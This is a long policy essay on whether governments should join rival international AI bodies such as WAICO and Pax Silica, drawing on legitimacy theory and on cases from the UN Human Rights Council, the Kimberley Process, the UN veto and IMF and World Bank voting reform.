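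Kazakhstan's minerals give it some protection. Washington wants them because China has used its near-monopoly over some critical minerals to retaliate in the two countries' tariff war. Expelling Kazakhstan from Pax Silica would deprive the coalition of a supplier it had just celebrated recruiting, and might push that supplier towards China, so the threat of expulsion is not very convincing. The same threat would be more convincing to a country that needs American chips and has no scarce resource to offer in return.

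This pressure differs from the kind Gruber describes. Canada and the United States did not have to threaten Mexico in 1988, because their agreement changed its situation by itself. The draft letter threatens a deliberate penalty, so its effect depends on whether countries believe Washington will carry out the threat, which it could withdraw at any time. But the United States has a great deal to withhold, and its export laws let it restrict advanced chips whether or not a country belongs to Pax Silica. A government that kept both memberships and heard no objection could still wait longer for chip licences.

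### What exclusivity does to the price of early entry

Governments routinely belong to overlapping institutions. Serbia is a founder of WAICO and co-chaired the Global Partnership on AI in 2025. Georgia has signed both WAICO's agreement and the Council of Europe's convention. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, all WAICO founders, also endorsed Norway and Finland's call to keep AI under human control. None of these combinations appears to have caused difficulty. As long as governments can hold overlapping memberships, joining a weak or flawed body early carries little risk. If the body turns out to be useless, the member has lost some fees and its diplomats' time.

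Once sponsors insist on exclusivity, the main drawback of joining one body is being unable to join the other. In a simplified example, a government is considering two new bodies. Each is equally likely to turn out to be worth 4 or nothing to the government, and neither outcome affects the other. The government can join one now or wait until it can see how both have developed.

| Rule | Value of joining now | Value of waiting |
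|---|---|---|
| A country may join both | 4 | 4 minus the cost of delay |
| A country may join only one | 2 | 3 minus the cost of delay |

If the government may join both bodies, it expects 2 from each, and waiting gives it no advantage because a useless membership does no harm in the example. If it may join only one and must pick now, it expects 2. If it waits, it can choose a body that works, and there is a three-in-four chance that at least one will, so waiting is worth 3 before subtracting any loss from delay. Exclusivity therefore halves the value of joining early and gives the government a reason to wait, unless the loss from delay would be more than 1.

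A sponsor that demands exclusivity to win members can therefore discourage them from joining any body at all. India's and Singapore's behaviour towards WAICO could reflect such caution, but it could equally reflect a preference for American technology. The demand works better for the sponsor with more to offer from the start. If one body is already supplying chips and investment while the other is still writing its rules of procedure, many governments will join the first rather than wait.

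Delay could also put a government at a serious disadvantage. A late applicant to WAICO might face rules of procedure and a scale of contributions that others have settled, while a late applicant to Pax Silica might find that the best projects already have partners. But the example assumes that a choice is final. WAICO lets members leave after a year, and the Pax Silica declaration isn't binding. A government that can switch easily loses less by choosing wrongly. It should ask the sponsors of both bodies whether they would admit it if it changed its mind, because a right to leave one is of limited use if the other has stopped accepting members.

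Kazakhstan's course has an advantage that the table does not show. Because it joined both before anyone had forbidden it, the country receives whatever each offers for as long as the arrangement lasts, and it will know more about both when somebody makes it choose. The risk is that Washington will expel it instead of asking it to decide, or will demand a painful concession as proof of loyalty. The draft's phrase "choose deliberately" suggests that countries would get a choice, but they can't rely on that because the draft was leaked and may have been abandoned.

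Indonesia, by contrast, had not joined Pax Silica when Reuters examined the question, so it has no seat there to lose. By signing in Shanghai, it may have given up the option of joining later, along with some American goodwill on chips and models. Since its signature does not yet oblige it to do much, it could use the consultation clause in its trade agreement to find out how strongly Washington objects before it ratifies. If Washington expresses only vague concern, Indonesia would lose little by ratifying. If Washington names particular licences or investments that it would withhold, Indonesia can compare them with what WAICO has offered by then.

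Exclusivity is more damaging for an oversight body than for a supply-chain coalition. A coalition that secures minerals can work well for its members while a rival does the same elsewhere. A body that shares warnings about dangerous AI incidents needs reports from the countries with the most capable systems, currently mainly the United States and China. If countries had to choose a camp, a warning from a Chinese laboratory might reach only WAICO's members, and an American one might never reach Indonesia. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China have agreed to set up would help only those two countries unless they passed the information on.

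A government that cares mainly about such risks therefore has a reason to resist exclusivity itself, even if it could accept the terms of either body. It will probably achieve more by acting with other governments. Washington could expel one small member of Pax Silica without losing much, but would find it much harder to expel ten of them, or any group that included Japan or South Korea.

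## How membership lends legitimacy to a defective body

A government that joins a body with flawed terms can do harm even if it benefits itself, because its membership may persuade others to accept the rules. The two-period comparison included this harm as the legitimation cost, with an invented value. Real values are hard to find, and people who agree about a body's faults often disagree about how large this harm is. American administrations of both parties have criticised the UN Human Rights Council in much the same words since 2006, yet the United States has joined it twice and left it twice.

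### Two kinds of legitimacy

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two kinds of legitimacy, and an institution can have either without the other. It is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which means the right to make rules and to penalize those who break them or reward those who follow them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right.

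A new member mainly affects the belief that the body is legitimate. When WAICO grew from 29 to 38 signatories, its voting rules stayed the same and it still had no inspectors, but the longer list looks more convincing.

The belief can then spread in several ways. A small foreign ministry cannot study every draft charter, so it copies what similar countries have done. Once a democracy joins, campaigners who used to point out that none would need a more complicated argument. Members pay contributions and send officials, and their presence reassures outside donors and experts that working with the body won't damage their reputations. Rival proposals also lose support, because a government that sends two of its three AI diplomats to one body's committees has only one left to work on a better design.

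How much legitimacy a member adds depends on how strongly observers treat its joining as evidence that the body is sound. Suppose observers give a new AI body a 30% chance of being sound, and know that a careful government joins 80% of sound bodies and 40% of defective ones. If that government joins, they should raise their estimate to 46%. If it declines, they should lower it to 12.5%. The estimate should stay at 30% if the government joins every body, or if everybody knows it joined for the free training. A government that wants the benefits without endorsing the rules can therefore lend the body less legitimacy by explaining publicly why it joined and which terms it objects to. This only works on people who hear the explanation, though, and many will see only the list of members.

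### A standard short of justice

Buchanan and Keohane wanted a test of whether an institution has the right to rule that people with different ideas of justice could share. Institutions such as the WTO are useful only if many governments support the same one, and each government would prefer a somewhat different version. If everyone held out for an institution that was fully just by their own standards, none would exist. Progress towards justice also requires effective institutions, so supporting only just ones would hinder that progress.

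They argue that the consent of states is not enough to make an institution legitimate, because many governments do not represent their people and a weak state can hardly refuse to join the WTO when staying out would harm it so much. They also reject global democracy as a test, because it isn't available. But they presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democratic states that respect rights continue to consent to it. A democracy that joins a body therefore adds a little to the body's right to rule as well as to its reputation, though membership cannot make up for serious failings.

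Their own standard has three main criteria:

| Criterion | What the institution must do |
|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | Not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of the least disputed human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence |
| Comparative benefit | Provide benefits that people could not otherwise get; a feasible alternative that would do much better, without excessive costs of switching, counts against it |
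| Institutional integrity | Not depart grossly from its own procedures and stated goals |

The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme is cited as an example of poor integrity. It let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while under sanctions, but more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these criteria, and people disagree about what it ought to be doing. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require the institution to give outsiders usable information about its work, justify its more controversial policies in public, and allow challenges to its goals and to its choice of whom it answers to. Independent groups must also exist to check and explain the information. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic inspect it,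 so that the buyer can reasonably assume something is wrong.

An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of the three criteria it meets, and the more fully it meets them, but none is strictly required. In extraordinary circumstances, an institution may fail one or two and still deserve support, for instance if there is no feasible alternative, having no institution would be bad enough, and it has the means and political will to correct the failing. By this reasoning, an AI inspectorate whose votes unfairly favoured rich countries could deserve support if the only alternative was no inspection. It would be harder to defend if governments could set up a fairer one within a year, or if it kept its findings from outsiders.

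Deciding what is feasible is difficult. Sponsors tend to present their own proposal as the only realistic one, and every government that joins makes an alternative less likely. A defective body can therefore come closer to meeting the standard simply because enough governments have joined it. A founding government should ask what was feasible before it signed as well as what is feasible now.

### Rotten compromises and degrees of complicity

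The philosopher Avishai Margalit, in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), argued that some agreements are wrong whatever they achieve. He called a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat people as human. He considered the US Constitution's concessions to slavery rotten. If a compromise was not rotten, he would accept a good deal of unfairness for the sake of peace.

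Margalit's limit rules out very few AI bodies, because defects such as unequal votes or missing inspectors do not come close to it. It would rule out a body whose agreed work included helping a government persecute a minority with surveillance software, even if that body also shared warnings that saved lives elsewhere. Buchanan and Keohane would also presume such a body illegitimate, but unlike Margalit, they allow for exceptions in extraordinary circumstances.

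Most real cases call for a judgement of degree. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin proposed a way to make that judgement. They consider someone complicit if that person contributes to another's wrongdoing and knows it, or ought to. Blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly the contributor acted, how much the contribution mattered, and how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A contribution matters more if it is central to the wrong and hard to reverse. The first three factors multiply, so a trivial contribution carries little blame even if the wrong is grave, unless the contributor wanted the wrong to happen.

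Lepora and Goodin also thought complicity could be the right choice. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid agencies fed and treated refugees in camps in Zaire that the killers controlled, and some of the aid sustained the killers. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left that November, while other sections stayed longer. On Lepora and Goodin's approach, an agency that stayed could admit it was helping murderers and still argue that it was saving enough people to justify this.

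The most useful question for a state considering an oversight body is usually how much its membership would contribute. A government bears more responsibility for what the body does if the body could not start or appear respectable without it than if it is the thirtieth member of a body that would have gone ahead anyway. An easy exit also helps, because it makes the contribution more reversible.

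### The American refusal of 2006

The UN Commission on Human Rights lost much of its standing because governments with bad records sat on it. Libya chaired it in 2003. Secretary-General Kofi Annan proposed replacing it with a smaller council whose members would each need two thirds of the General Assembly's votes. The council's final terms required only a majority of the UN's members.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Establishes New Human Rights Council* (2006) records the vote on 15 March as 170 to 4, with 3 abstentions. Israel, the Marshall Islands and Palau joined the United States in voting no. In *Explanation of Vote by Ambassador John R. Bolton* (2006), Bolton objected mainly to the rules on membership. The United States had wanted a two-thirds threshold for electing members and a bar on countries under UN sanctions for human rights abuses or terrorism. The resolution only asked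 governments to "take into account" a candidate's record, and it made suspending a member harder than electing one.

Bolton did not want victims of abuse to think that the UN was willing to settle for "good enough". This looks like the attitude that Buchanan and Keohane criticised in the same year, when they warned against making the best the enemy of the good. But Bolton also said he lacked confidence that the Council would be any better than the Commission. That objection is valid by their standard, because a Council that was no better would offer no comparative benefit.

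The following month the United States decided not to stand for a seat on the UN Human Rights Council. According to JURIST's *US will not seek election to new UN Human Rights Council* (2006), the State Department said that the Council's credibility depended on its membership, and promised to campaign for candidates with a real commitment to human rights. The United States thus relied on the countries it supported to make the Council credible. In 2008 it withheld its share of the Council's budget, and that June it announced that it would engage "only in matters of deep national interest" (Congressional Research Service, 2009).

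### Joining in 2009, and what changed

The Obama administration made nearly the same criticisms. It called the Council's direction "disturbing" and the Council's criticism of Israel unbalanced. But it thought the United States would do better as "part of the conversation", and the country won a seat in May 2009. Duguid (2009), in *U.S. to Run for Election to the UN Human Rights Council*, quotes Susan Rice, the ambassador to the UN, who believed "working from within" could make the Council more effective. The administration also had in mind the Council's review of its own structure, due in 2011.

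The Council calls special sessions to deal with urgent situations, and its choice of subjects for them is one measurable part of its conduct. The first row of this table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service (2009), and the second compares them with the Service's later count (2014). The last two rows continue the count from the Council's list of sessions.

| Period | US a member? | Special sessions | On the Palestinian territories or Lebanon |
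|---|---|---|---|
| June 2006 to June 2009 | No | 11 | 5 |
| June 2009 to February 2014 | Yes | 9 | 1 |
| February 2014 to June 2018 | Yes, except in 2016 | 8 | 2 |
| June 2018 to January 2021 | No | 0 | 0 |

The share of special sessions about Israel's conduct fell from 45% to 11% after the United States joined. Some of the fall probably reflects events rather than American membership. Israel fought wars in Lebanon in 2006 and in Gaza in the winter of 2008–09, while four of the nine sessions in the second period dealt with Syria, then in civil war. When Israel and Hamas fought again in July 2014, the Council held a special session on Gaza despite American membership, and the United States cast the only vote against the resulting resolution. If American membership had been holding the old pattern back, one would also expect the pattern to have returned after the United States left in 2018,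 but it did not.

The Council's investigations give somewhat better evidence of American influence. The Council had ended its special scrutiny of Belarus and Cuba in 2007, but while the United States was a member, the Council appointed independent investigators for Iran, Syria and Belarus. The Forward's *U.S. Rejoins U.N. Human Rights Council* reports that a State Department official, Paula Schriefer, counted these appointments among American successes. Other members had their own reasons to act after the crackdowns in Belarus following its 2010 election and in Syria from 2011, but the resolutions still needed someone to draft them and gather votes.

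The rules Bolton had complained about did not change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Human Rights Council* (2011), the United States and others felt that the 2011 review did too little about the focus on Israel or the lack of any mechanism for ensuring credible membership. The strongest governments also still escaped censure. Neuer (2017), who directs the monitoring group UN Watch, told the Senate that the Council had passed no resolution for victims in China. In October 2022, with the United States again a member, the Council voted 19 to 17 against debating a UN report on Xinjiang.

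These figures measure what the United States gained by joining, but not any protection abusive governments got from the legitimacy of sitting beside a respected democracy.

### Two departures and a return

The first Trump administration spent a year trying to change the UN Human Rights Council before withdrawing from it in June 2018. Haley (2018) said in *Speech Announcing U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Human Rights Council* that her team had met more than 125 governments and circulated draft texts. She said almost all of them agreed in private that the Council needed major changes, but none would fight for those changes openly. During that effort, the General Assembly elected the Democratic Republic of Congo to the Council while people were still discovering mass graves there. The Council would not hold a meeting on Venezuela, which was a member. That year it had passed more resolutions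 against Israel than against North Korea, Iran and Syria combined.

Several allies had urged Haley to stay because American participation was the Council's "last shred of credibility". She gave that as the reason for the United States to leave. Both sides therefore believed that American membership made the Council more credible, but they disagreed about whether the Council deserved that credibility.

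The Council carried on without the United States. Iceland took its seat and in 2019 won a resolution on killings in the Philippines' war on drugs, so critics of abusive governments lost a powerful ally but not necessarily a vote. The withdrawal did not bring reform either. In CBS News' *Biden administration to "reengage" with U.N. Human Rights Council*, Secretary of State Antony Blinken called the Council flawed but said that leaving had done "nothing to encourage meaningful change" and had created a vacuum that authoritarian governments used. The United States returned as an observer in 2021 and was a member from 2022 to 2024. UN Watch's *Statement on U.S. Rejoining UN Human Rights Council* (2021) supported American leadership at the UN but warned that rejoining "lends legitimacy" to a council on which non-democracies held 60% of the seats.

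American membership of the UN Human Rights Council had already lapsed when President Trump ended participation again in February 2025. In *Executive Order 14199* (Federal Register, 2025), he stopped funding and accused the Council of letting human rights abusers shield themselves from scrutiny. Israel announced that week that it would also leave. Nicaragua left later that month, after UN experts had criticised its government, so states with quite different motives can imitate an exit.

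The second Trump administration has taken the argument about legitimacy further than the first. Every UN member undergoes a human rights review about every five years, whether or not it sits on the Human Rights Council, and it can ignore the recommendations other governments make. The United States took part in 2020 despite having left the Council. But in August 2025 a State Department official said that taking part "implies endorsement of the [Human Rights] Council's mandate and activities", according to TimesLIVE's *Rights advocates slam US over withdrawal from key UN report* (2025). American officials stayed away that November, and The Independent's *US skips human rights review by UN body* notes that the Council cannot hold a review without the country concerned. The Council rescheduled the review for November 2026 and then postponed it again until January, according to the Los Angeles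 Times' *UN body agrees to postpone review of U.S. rights record* (2026).

If answering an institution's questions endorses it, so does almost any contact with it, and a government can use its own absence to dismiss the institution's findings. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that American personnel may have committed war crimes in strikes on a school and a sports complex in Iran. UNN's *The United States explained its withdrawal from the UN Human Rights Council* (2026) reports that the State Department cited its reasons for leaving the Council and did not consider the findings credible. The same mission had accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, which is evidence against the charge that the Council only appeases repressive regimes. A government that says it is withholding legitimacy on principle is more credible if it accepts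 scrutiny elsewhere.

### Global Witness and the Kimberley Process

Campaign groups have faced the same choice, including in technology-industry bodies. Global Witness, which had exposed how diamonds funded Angola's civil war, helped bring about the Kimberley Process. Since 2003, this scheme has required governments to certify that rough diamonds are conflict-free. Global Witness took part as a non-voting observer, and its presence helped make the scheme credible to shoppers.

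Global Witness left the Kimberley Process, the diamond certification scheme, in December 2011. A month earlier, the participating governments had agreed to let companies export diamonds from Zimbabwe's Marange fields, where soldiers had reportedly killed about 200 miners in 2008. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebels, so the definition does not cover diamonds linked to killings by a government's own army. Global Witness also complained of weak responses to smuggling from Ivory Coast and to violations by Venezuela, and argued that most consumers still could not be sure where their diamonds came from.

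No government followed Global Witness out of the Kimberley Process. Participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another, so exporters need the scheme's certificate whatever campaigners think of it. Other campaign groups also stayed, including Partnership Africa Canada, which didn't leave until 2017. The United States chaired the scheme in 2012 and tried to widen its definition of conflict diamonds, and members were still arguing about the definition more than a decade later.

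Global Witness's departure probably damaged the scheme's reputation among journalists and shoppers, though the news from Marange would have done so anyway. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the G7 governments set up their own restrictions on Russian diamonds because they could not act through the Kimberley Process, where Russia can block a consensus. They evidently no longer considered the certificate enough, but the consensus rule would have been the same if Global Witness had stayed.

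A respected member matters most to a body that depends on its own reputation. An AI body that mainly gave safe models a public seal of approval could lose a good deal if a well-known participant walked out, while one that controlled access to chips or markets could carry on much as before.

### Serbia's signature and the case for WAICO

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, described it as a wake-up call that Serbia, a European state, was "lending early legitimacy" to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). He was less surprised by the involvement of Russia and Belarus.

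Caster thinks WAICO can matter without replacing existing institutions, because bodies that bring governments together, train officials and set standards gradually shape what people regard as international best practice. WAICO's members could then promote the Chinese approach in more influential forums. In his view, that approach lets states control information without regard for human rights law. He concedes that China's bid for leadership has so far been more aspiration than impact. WAICO has not yet adopted any rules that would confirm or refute his prediction.

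The Serbian government gave no opinion on any of this when it approved membership in June. Its statement, reported in Tanjug's *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026), mentioned scientific cooperation, shared experience and joint research projects. A month earlier, Serbia had signed an AI memorandum with China in Beijing. An observer who knew this could take the signature as a sign of good relations with Beijing rather than a considered judgement of WAICO's rules, and would then have little reason to think better of the organisation.

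Serbia is also a candidate for EU membership. Katiq, in *SHBA-ja paralajmëron Serbinë për afrimin me Kinën në fushën e IA-së*, quotes a European Commission spokesperson as saying that Serbia has committed to aligning its laws with the EU's AI rules. If it does, it could argue inside WAICO for the protections it applies at home, or its presence could make WAICO look compatible with those protections when WAICO isn't. By Lepora and Goodin's test, Serbia's contribution was modest, since WAICO needs only three ratifications to start and lets members leave with a year's notice. Any contribution it made was almost entirely to how the list of founders looks to other Europeans.

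Supporters of WAICO can answer that developing countries gain skills and a voice they lack elsewhere. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, along with cooperation centres for regional groups such as the African Union. The supply of American AI has also looked less dependable since June 2026, when the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's newest models. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks that China may seem the steadier partner and that WAICO's appeal is access to AI capabilities.

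Training is a weaker reason to join WAICO than it looks. Xi promised 1,000 training places a year for the whole developing world, and he does not appear to have limited them to WAICO's members. Blablová describes the organisation as mostly a container for cooperation that China already carries on with individual countries, so a government might get the training without joining.

Each WAICO member's vote counts the same as China's, and developing countries would find it harder to get a vote elsewhere. Most have no seat in the main Western-led initiatives, and the UN's Global Dialogue includes every country but makes no decisions. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, a government with no better way to share influence over AI rules has a reasonable case for joining an imperfect body.

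Caster, however, objects partly on behalf of people whose governments censor them, and giving those governments a vote does not give those people a voice. Buchanan and Keohane's conditions on information and contestation are directly relevant here. WAICO's Council has yet to write its rules of procedure, so its founders can still ask for published documents, public reasons for decisions and access for independent groups. A founder that won these could answer ARTICLE 19 more convincingly than one that won only training places. Blablová adds that WAICO could benefit everyone by encouraging stricter testing of Chinese models, since some leading ones have proved easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western models.

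### What would count as evidence

People on both sides usually assert that a member's name gives a body legitimacy without checking whether it changed anyone's mind. Each way a name might confer legitimacy should leave evidence, but that evidence would also have another possible explanation.

| Supposed effect | Evidence for it | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Other states copy | Undecided governments cite the new member, or join sooner than similar governments with no ties to it | They wanted the same benefits |
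| Critics lose an example | Opponents drop an argument or the press softens after the member joins | Attention moved elsewhere |
| Money and staff follow | Donors or experts who had refused now take part | The sponsor raised its own spending |
| Rivals lose support | Governments abandon another proposal and give the member's choice as a reason | The proposal was already failing |

So far there are only hints that Serbia's membership has lent WAICO legitimacy. Georgia, another candidate for EU membership, signed two weeks after the ceremony and may have been following Serbia's example, but seven other countries signed in the same fortnight, and Georgia had its own partnership with China. No EU country has joined. Philenews, a Cypriot news site, reported in October that Beijing had offered the European Commission a place in WAICO. The offer suggests that China values European endorsement. What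 it would concede to get that endorsement, such as a change in the rules of procedure, would better indicate how much.

Survey experiments can test part of the theory. Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg showed people in Germany, Britain and the United States different statements about international organisations. Praise or criticism from governments and civil society groups affected people's confidence in the organisations more than the organisations' own statements did, and criticism had more effect than praise. If the same holds for AI bodies, a member that openly criticises the terms may reduce the body's legitimacy by more than it added by joining. But the experiments did not test the effect of membership, and they surveyed ordinary citizens rather than the officials who decide whether a country joins.

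The United States has moved in and out of the Human Rights Council. If its membership made the Council much more legitimate in other governments' eyes, some of them should have stopped cooperating after it left in 2018, but none stopped taking part in the five-yearly reviews. The United States is now refusing to take part in its own review. Eric Tistounet, the Council's first secretary, told the Associated Press that this could damage the credibility of the whole review system. Michael Posner, a former senior State Department official quoted by TimesLIVE, warned that it gives governments such as Iran, Russia and Sudan an excuse to do the same. As of November 2026 no other country had refused outright. Israel stayed away in 2013 but took part nine months later. If governments due for review in 2027 decline and cite the American example, that would be the clearest evidence yet that a single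 state's participation had been supporting the system.

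## Whether members can repair the terms from inside

Governments that join a body despite its flawed terms often tell their critics that they will fix the terms as members. The two-period comparison used an invented 10% chance of success. The real chance depends mostly on who has to agree to the change. Members of the UN, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) have sought changes from inside and won some, but they have rarely taken a privilege away from a government that could block the change.

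### What a repair requires

A formal amendment changes the founding text, which normally sets the share of members, votes, or both needed to amend it. If the governments that benefit from a rule have enough votes to stop an amendment, the rule lasts until they agree to give it up. Early rules therefore tend to persist, which political scientists call lock-in. Reformers have to offer the beneficiaries something or make a believable threat, such as leaving or withholding money.

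| Change | Threshold | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the UN Charter | Two thirds of members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | Any permanent member |
| Amending the IMF's treaty | Three fifths of members, with 85% of the votes | United States |
| Amending the World Bank's treaty | Three fifths of members, with 85% of the votes | United States |
| Issuing new World Bank shares to rebalance votes | 75% of the votes | Nobody |
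| Amending the AIIB's treaty | Two thirds of members, with 75% of the votes | China |

Members can also change an institution without amending its treaty, by reinterpreting the text or setting up a committee under existing powers. Both are quick, but a later majority can often reverse them just as quickly, and neither can normally change how votes or seats are allocated. A side agreement, such as the 1994 agreement on seabed mining, can change the allocation, but only if the states it disadvantages accept it.

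### The veto at San Francisco

Delegates from fifty countries wrote the UN Charter in San Francisco between April and June 1945. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China had prepared most of the draft, and the leaders of the first three had settled the Security Council's voting rule at Yalta that February. The Council could act only if its permanent members (those four countries and France) all agreed, except on procedure. A permanent member had to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but it could veto sanctions or the use of force against itself, and almost anything directed at an ally.

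Most smaller states accepted that the great powers would not let others send great-power armies to war. They objected mainly to the veto over conciliation, which would let one government stop the Council from investigating a dispute or recommending a settlement. Herbert Vere Evatt, Australia's external affairs minister, led the opposition. Dee's *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter* quotes *The New York Times*, which called him the most effective voice of the small powers.

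The Soviet Union wanted the veto to cover even the decision to discuss a dispute. It gave way in early June, and the Press Association's *Veto on Discussion* reported an agreement that no member could prevent discussion. The sponsors recorded this in a joint statement interpreting the Yalta formula, without changing the formula itself. In the same statement, they defended the veto over everything after discussion, arguing that an investigation could start a chain of events ending in the use of force.

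The Australian amendment would have removed the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes. Evatt knew it needed a two-thirds majority. In *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable to the acting prime minister, he reported its defeat on 13 June by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and 5 delegations absent. Even if every abstainer had supported it, it would have won only 25 of 45 votes, or 56%. Belgium, Canada and India abstained although they had declared support for Australia's general position.

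The smaller states had reason to be cautious. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* had earlier described the need to avoid anything that might make the Soviet Union leave the conference or refuse to sign or ratify. The Americans were equally firm. Senator Tom Connally told delegates they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say they had torn up the Charter, and he tore up a copy in front of them. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) traces the long debate over the scope of the veto and who should have it, and treats the outcome as avoidable. Perhaps the great powers would have accepted a narrower veto, but the smaller states could not find out without risking the whole organisation.

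They did win other concessions. Australian Geographic's *Defining Moments in Australian History* credits Evatt with widening the role of the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, and with strengthening the UN's social and economic work. The sponsors also offered a chance to revisit the Charter. If members had not held a review conference by the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, Article 109 required that session to consider calling one. A majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council could then call it, so no permanent member could veto the conference itself.

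Every permanent member could still veto the results of a review conference, because any changes to the Charter would need ratification by all five. In 1946 the Australian delegation at the United Nations reported that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, opposed any amendment of the Charter. In 1955 the General Assembly agreed in principle to hold a conference "at an appropriate time" and appointed a committee to consider the date, but no review conference has ever met.

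### What UN members did change

UN members did manage to enlarge the Security Council. By 1963 the UN had more than twice as many members as in 1945, largely because of decolonisation, and African and Asian states had few chances of a seat on the Council. That December the General Assembly voted by 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions, to raise the number of elected members from six to ten, taking the Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against the change and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members had ratified it by August 1965.

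The enlargement took away no permanent seat or veto, which made it much easier to accept than Evatt's amendment. Blocking it would also have offended dozens of new states whose support both sides in the Cold War wanted. It still strengthened the elected members. The Council had needed seven votes to act, so the six elected members needed the vote of at least one permanent member. It now needs nine, and nine elected members can pass a resolution by themselves if no permanent member vetoes it.

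Practice has altered the veto slightly as well. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which could mean that all five must vote yes. Since 1946, however, the Council has not counted an abstention as a veto, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. The permanent members had no reason to resist, since it let them express disapproval without blocking a resolution. In 2022 the General Assembly decided to hold a debate within ten working days of each veto. A government that vetoes a resolution now has to expect public criticism, but its veto still blocks the resolution.

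### Why two similar institutions changed at different speeds

Governments founded the IMF, which lends to countries in financial crisis, and the World Bank, which finances development, at Bretton Woods in 1944. In both, a member's votes depend mostly on how much capital it has subscribed. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* compares the IMF votes of the large rich countries with their shares of the world economy. Germany, Italy and Japan, which lost the Second World War and joined later, still had fewer votes for their economic size than the wartime Allies more than half a century after the founding.

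Lipscy attributes lock-in to a lack of competition. Many organisations can give development aid, including national agencies, regional banks and charities, so a government that dislikes the World Bank's terms can spend its money elsewhere. A government dissatisfied with the IMF has poorer alternatives, because a second crisis fund is hard to set up. It would have to be able to watch every economy, lend large sums at short notice and take the blame for unpopular conditions. If this is right, voting shares at the World Bank should follow changes in economic power faster than those at the IMF.

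He tested this on the two institutions in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015). They had the same members and similar rules, so neither factor could explain a difference between them. He assumed that the policy area determined members' outside options. Bargaining over the two institutions had diverged sharply, as his theory predicted.

Japan is his clearest example. In the early 1980s it had the world's second-largest market economy, wanted a matching share of votes, and threatened to withhold contributions. It became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984, but didn't reach second place at the IMF, tied with Germany, until a 1990 agreement. The threat was stronger at the Bank because Japan could spend the same money through its own aid programme or the Asian Development Bank. Japan proposed an Asian monetary fund in 1997, but the United States and the IMF opposed it and the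 proposal failed.

The United States kept its veto over amendments at the World Bank as Japan and other members gained larger shares of the votes. Its share was falling below the 20% it needed to block an amendment, so members raised the majority required to pass one from 80% to 85%, with effect from 1989.

A comparison of two institutions can't rule out other explanations. An IMF member's quota, the capital it subscribes, also helps determine how much it can borrow, so governments may fight harder over quotas than over World Bank shares. The World Bank has become much less flexible since Japan's campaign, even though it has more competitors than ever.

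The World Bank reviews its shareholding every five years. In the 2020 review, eleven groups of countries with 50.8% of the votes wanted to end without adjusting shareholdings, according to the Development Committee (2021), a committee of ministers that advises the Bank and the IMF. Six groups with 21.7% wanted more work on the options.

The next review also ended without new shares. The Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) compared each country's holding with an agreed formula, which gives 80% of the weight to economic size and 20% to contributions to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. It found 45 members under-represented, with 47.5% of the shares between them, and 144 over-represented. If votes matched shares exactly, the under-represented countries would have needed another 27.5% of the vote to reach the 75%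 threshold. That is more than half of what the over-represented countries held, so many governments would have had to vote to reduce their own influence.

The Bank's directors instead recommended smaller measures that need no amendment. They proposed expanding a secondment programme for borrowing countries' officials to 35 places a year, once they find the money, and setting up a working group for low-income countries, which have only 2% of the votes. They also proposed making permanent a pilot scheme that gives an extra research analyst to offices representing at least twenty countries. Proposals for an all-elected board and for a second majority test when choosing the Bank's president needed an amendment but fell short of the required 85%.

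Vestergaard and Wade (2025), who interviewed directors and staff, blame the stalemate on American resistance to a larger Chinese vote and on European governments that will not give up their privileges on the board. Competition evidently does not guarantee repair when the members who benefit from the existing terms fear the country that would gain. Under the formula, a fuller correction would have helped mainly large economies. The poorest members had won protection against losing votes, which was probably worth more to them than the correction.

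### Five years for the IMF's 2010 reform

In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double its quotas and shift about 6% of the total towards emerging economies and other under-represented members. China's voting share was to rise from about 3.8% to 6.1%, making it the third-largest member. The package also included a treaty amendment under which members would elect the whole executive board, and the new quotas could not take effect until the amendment did.

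The amendment needed acceptance by three fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes. By 2015 well over a hundred members had accepted it. But the United States held almost 17% of the votes, so the other 187 members together held only a little over 83%. The Obama administration supported the reform, which would leave the United States with about 16.5% of the votes, still enough for a veto. Congress, which had to approve the reform, delayed until December 2015. It came into force on 26 January 2016, more than five years after the governors had agreed on it.

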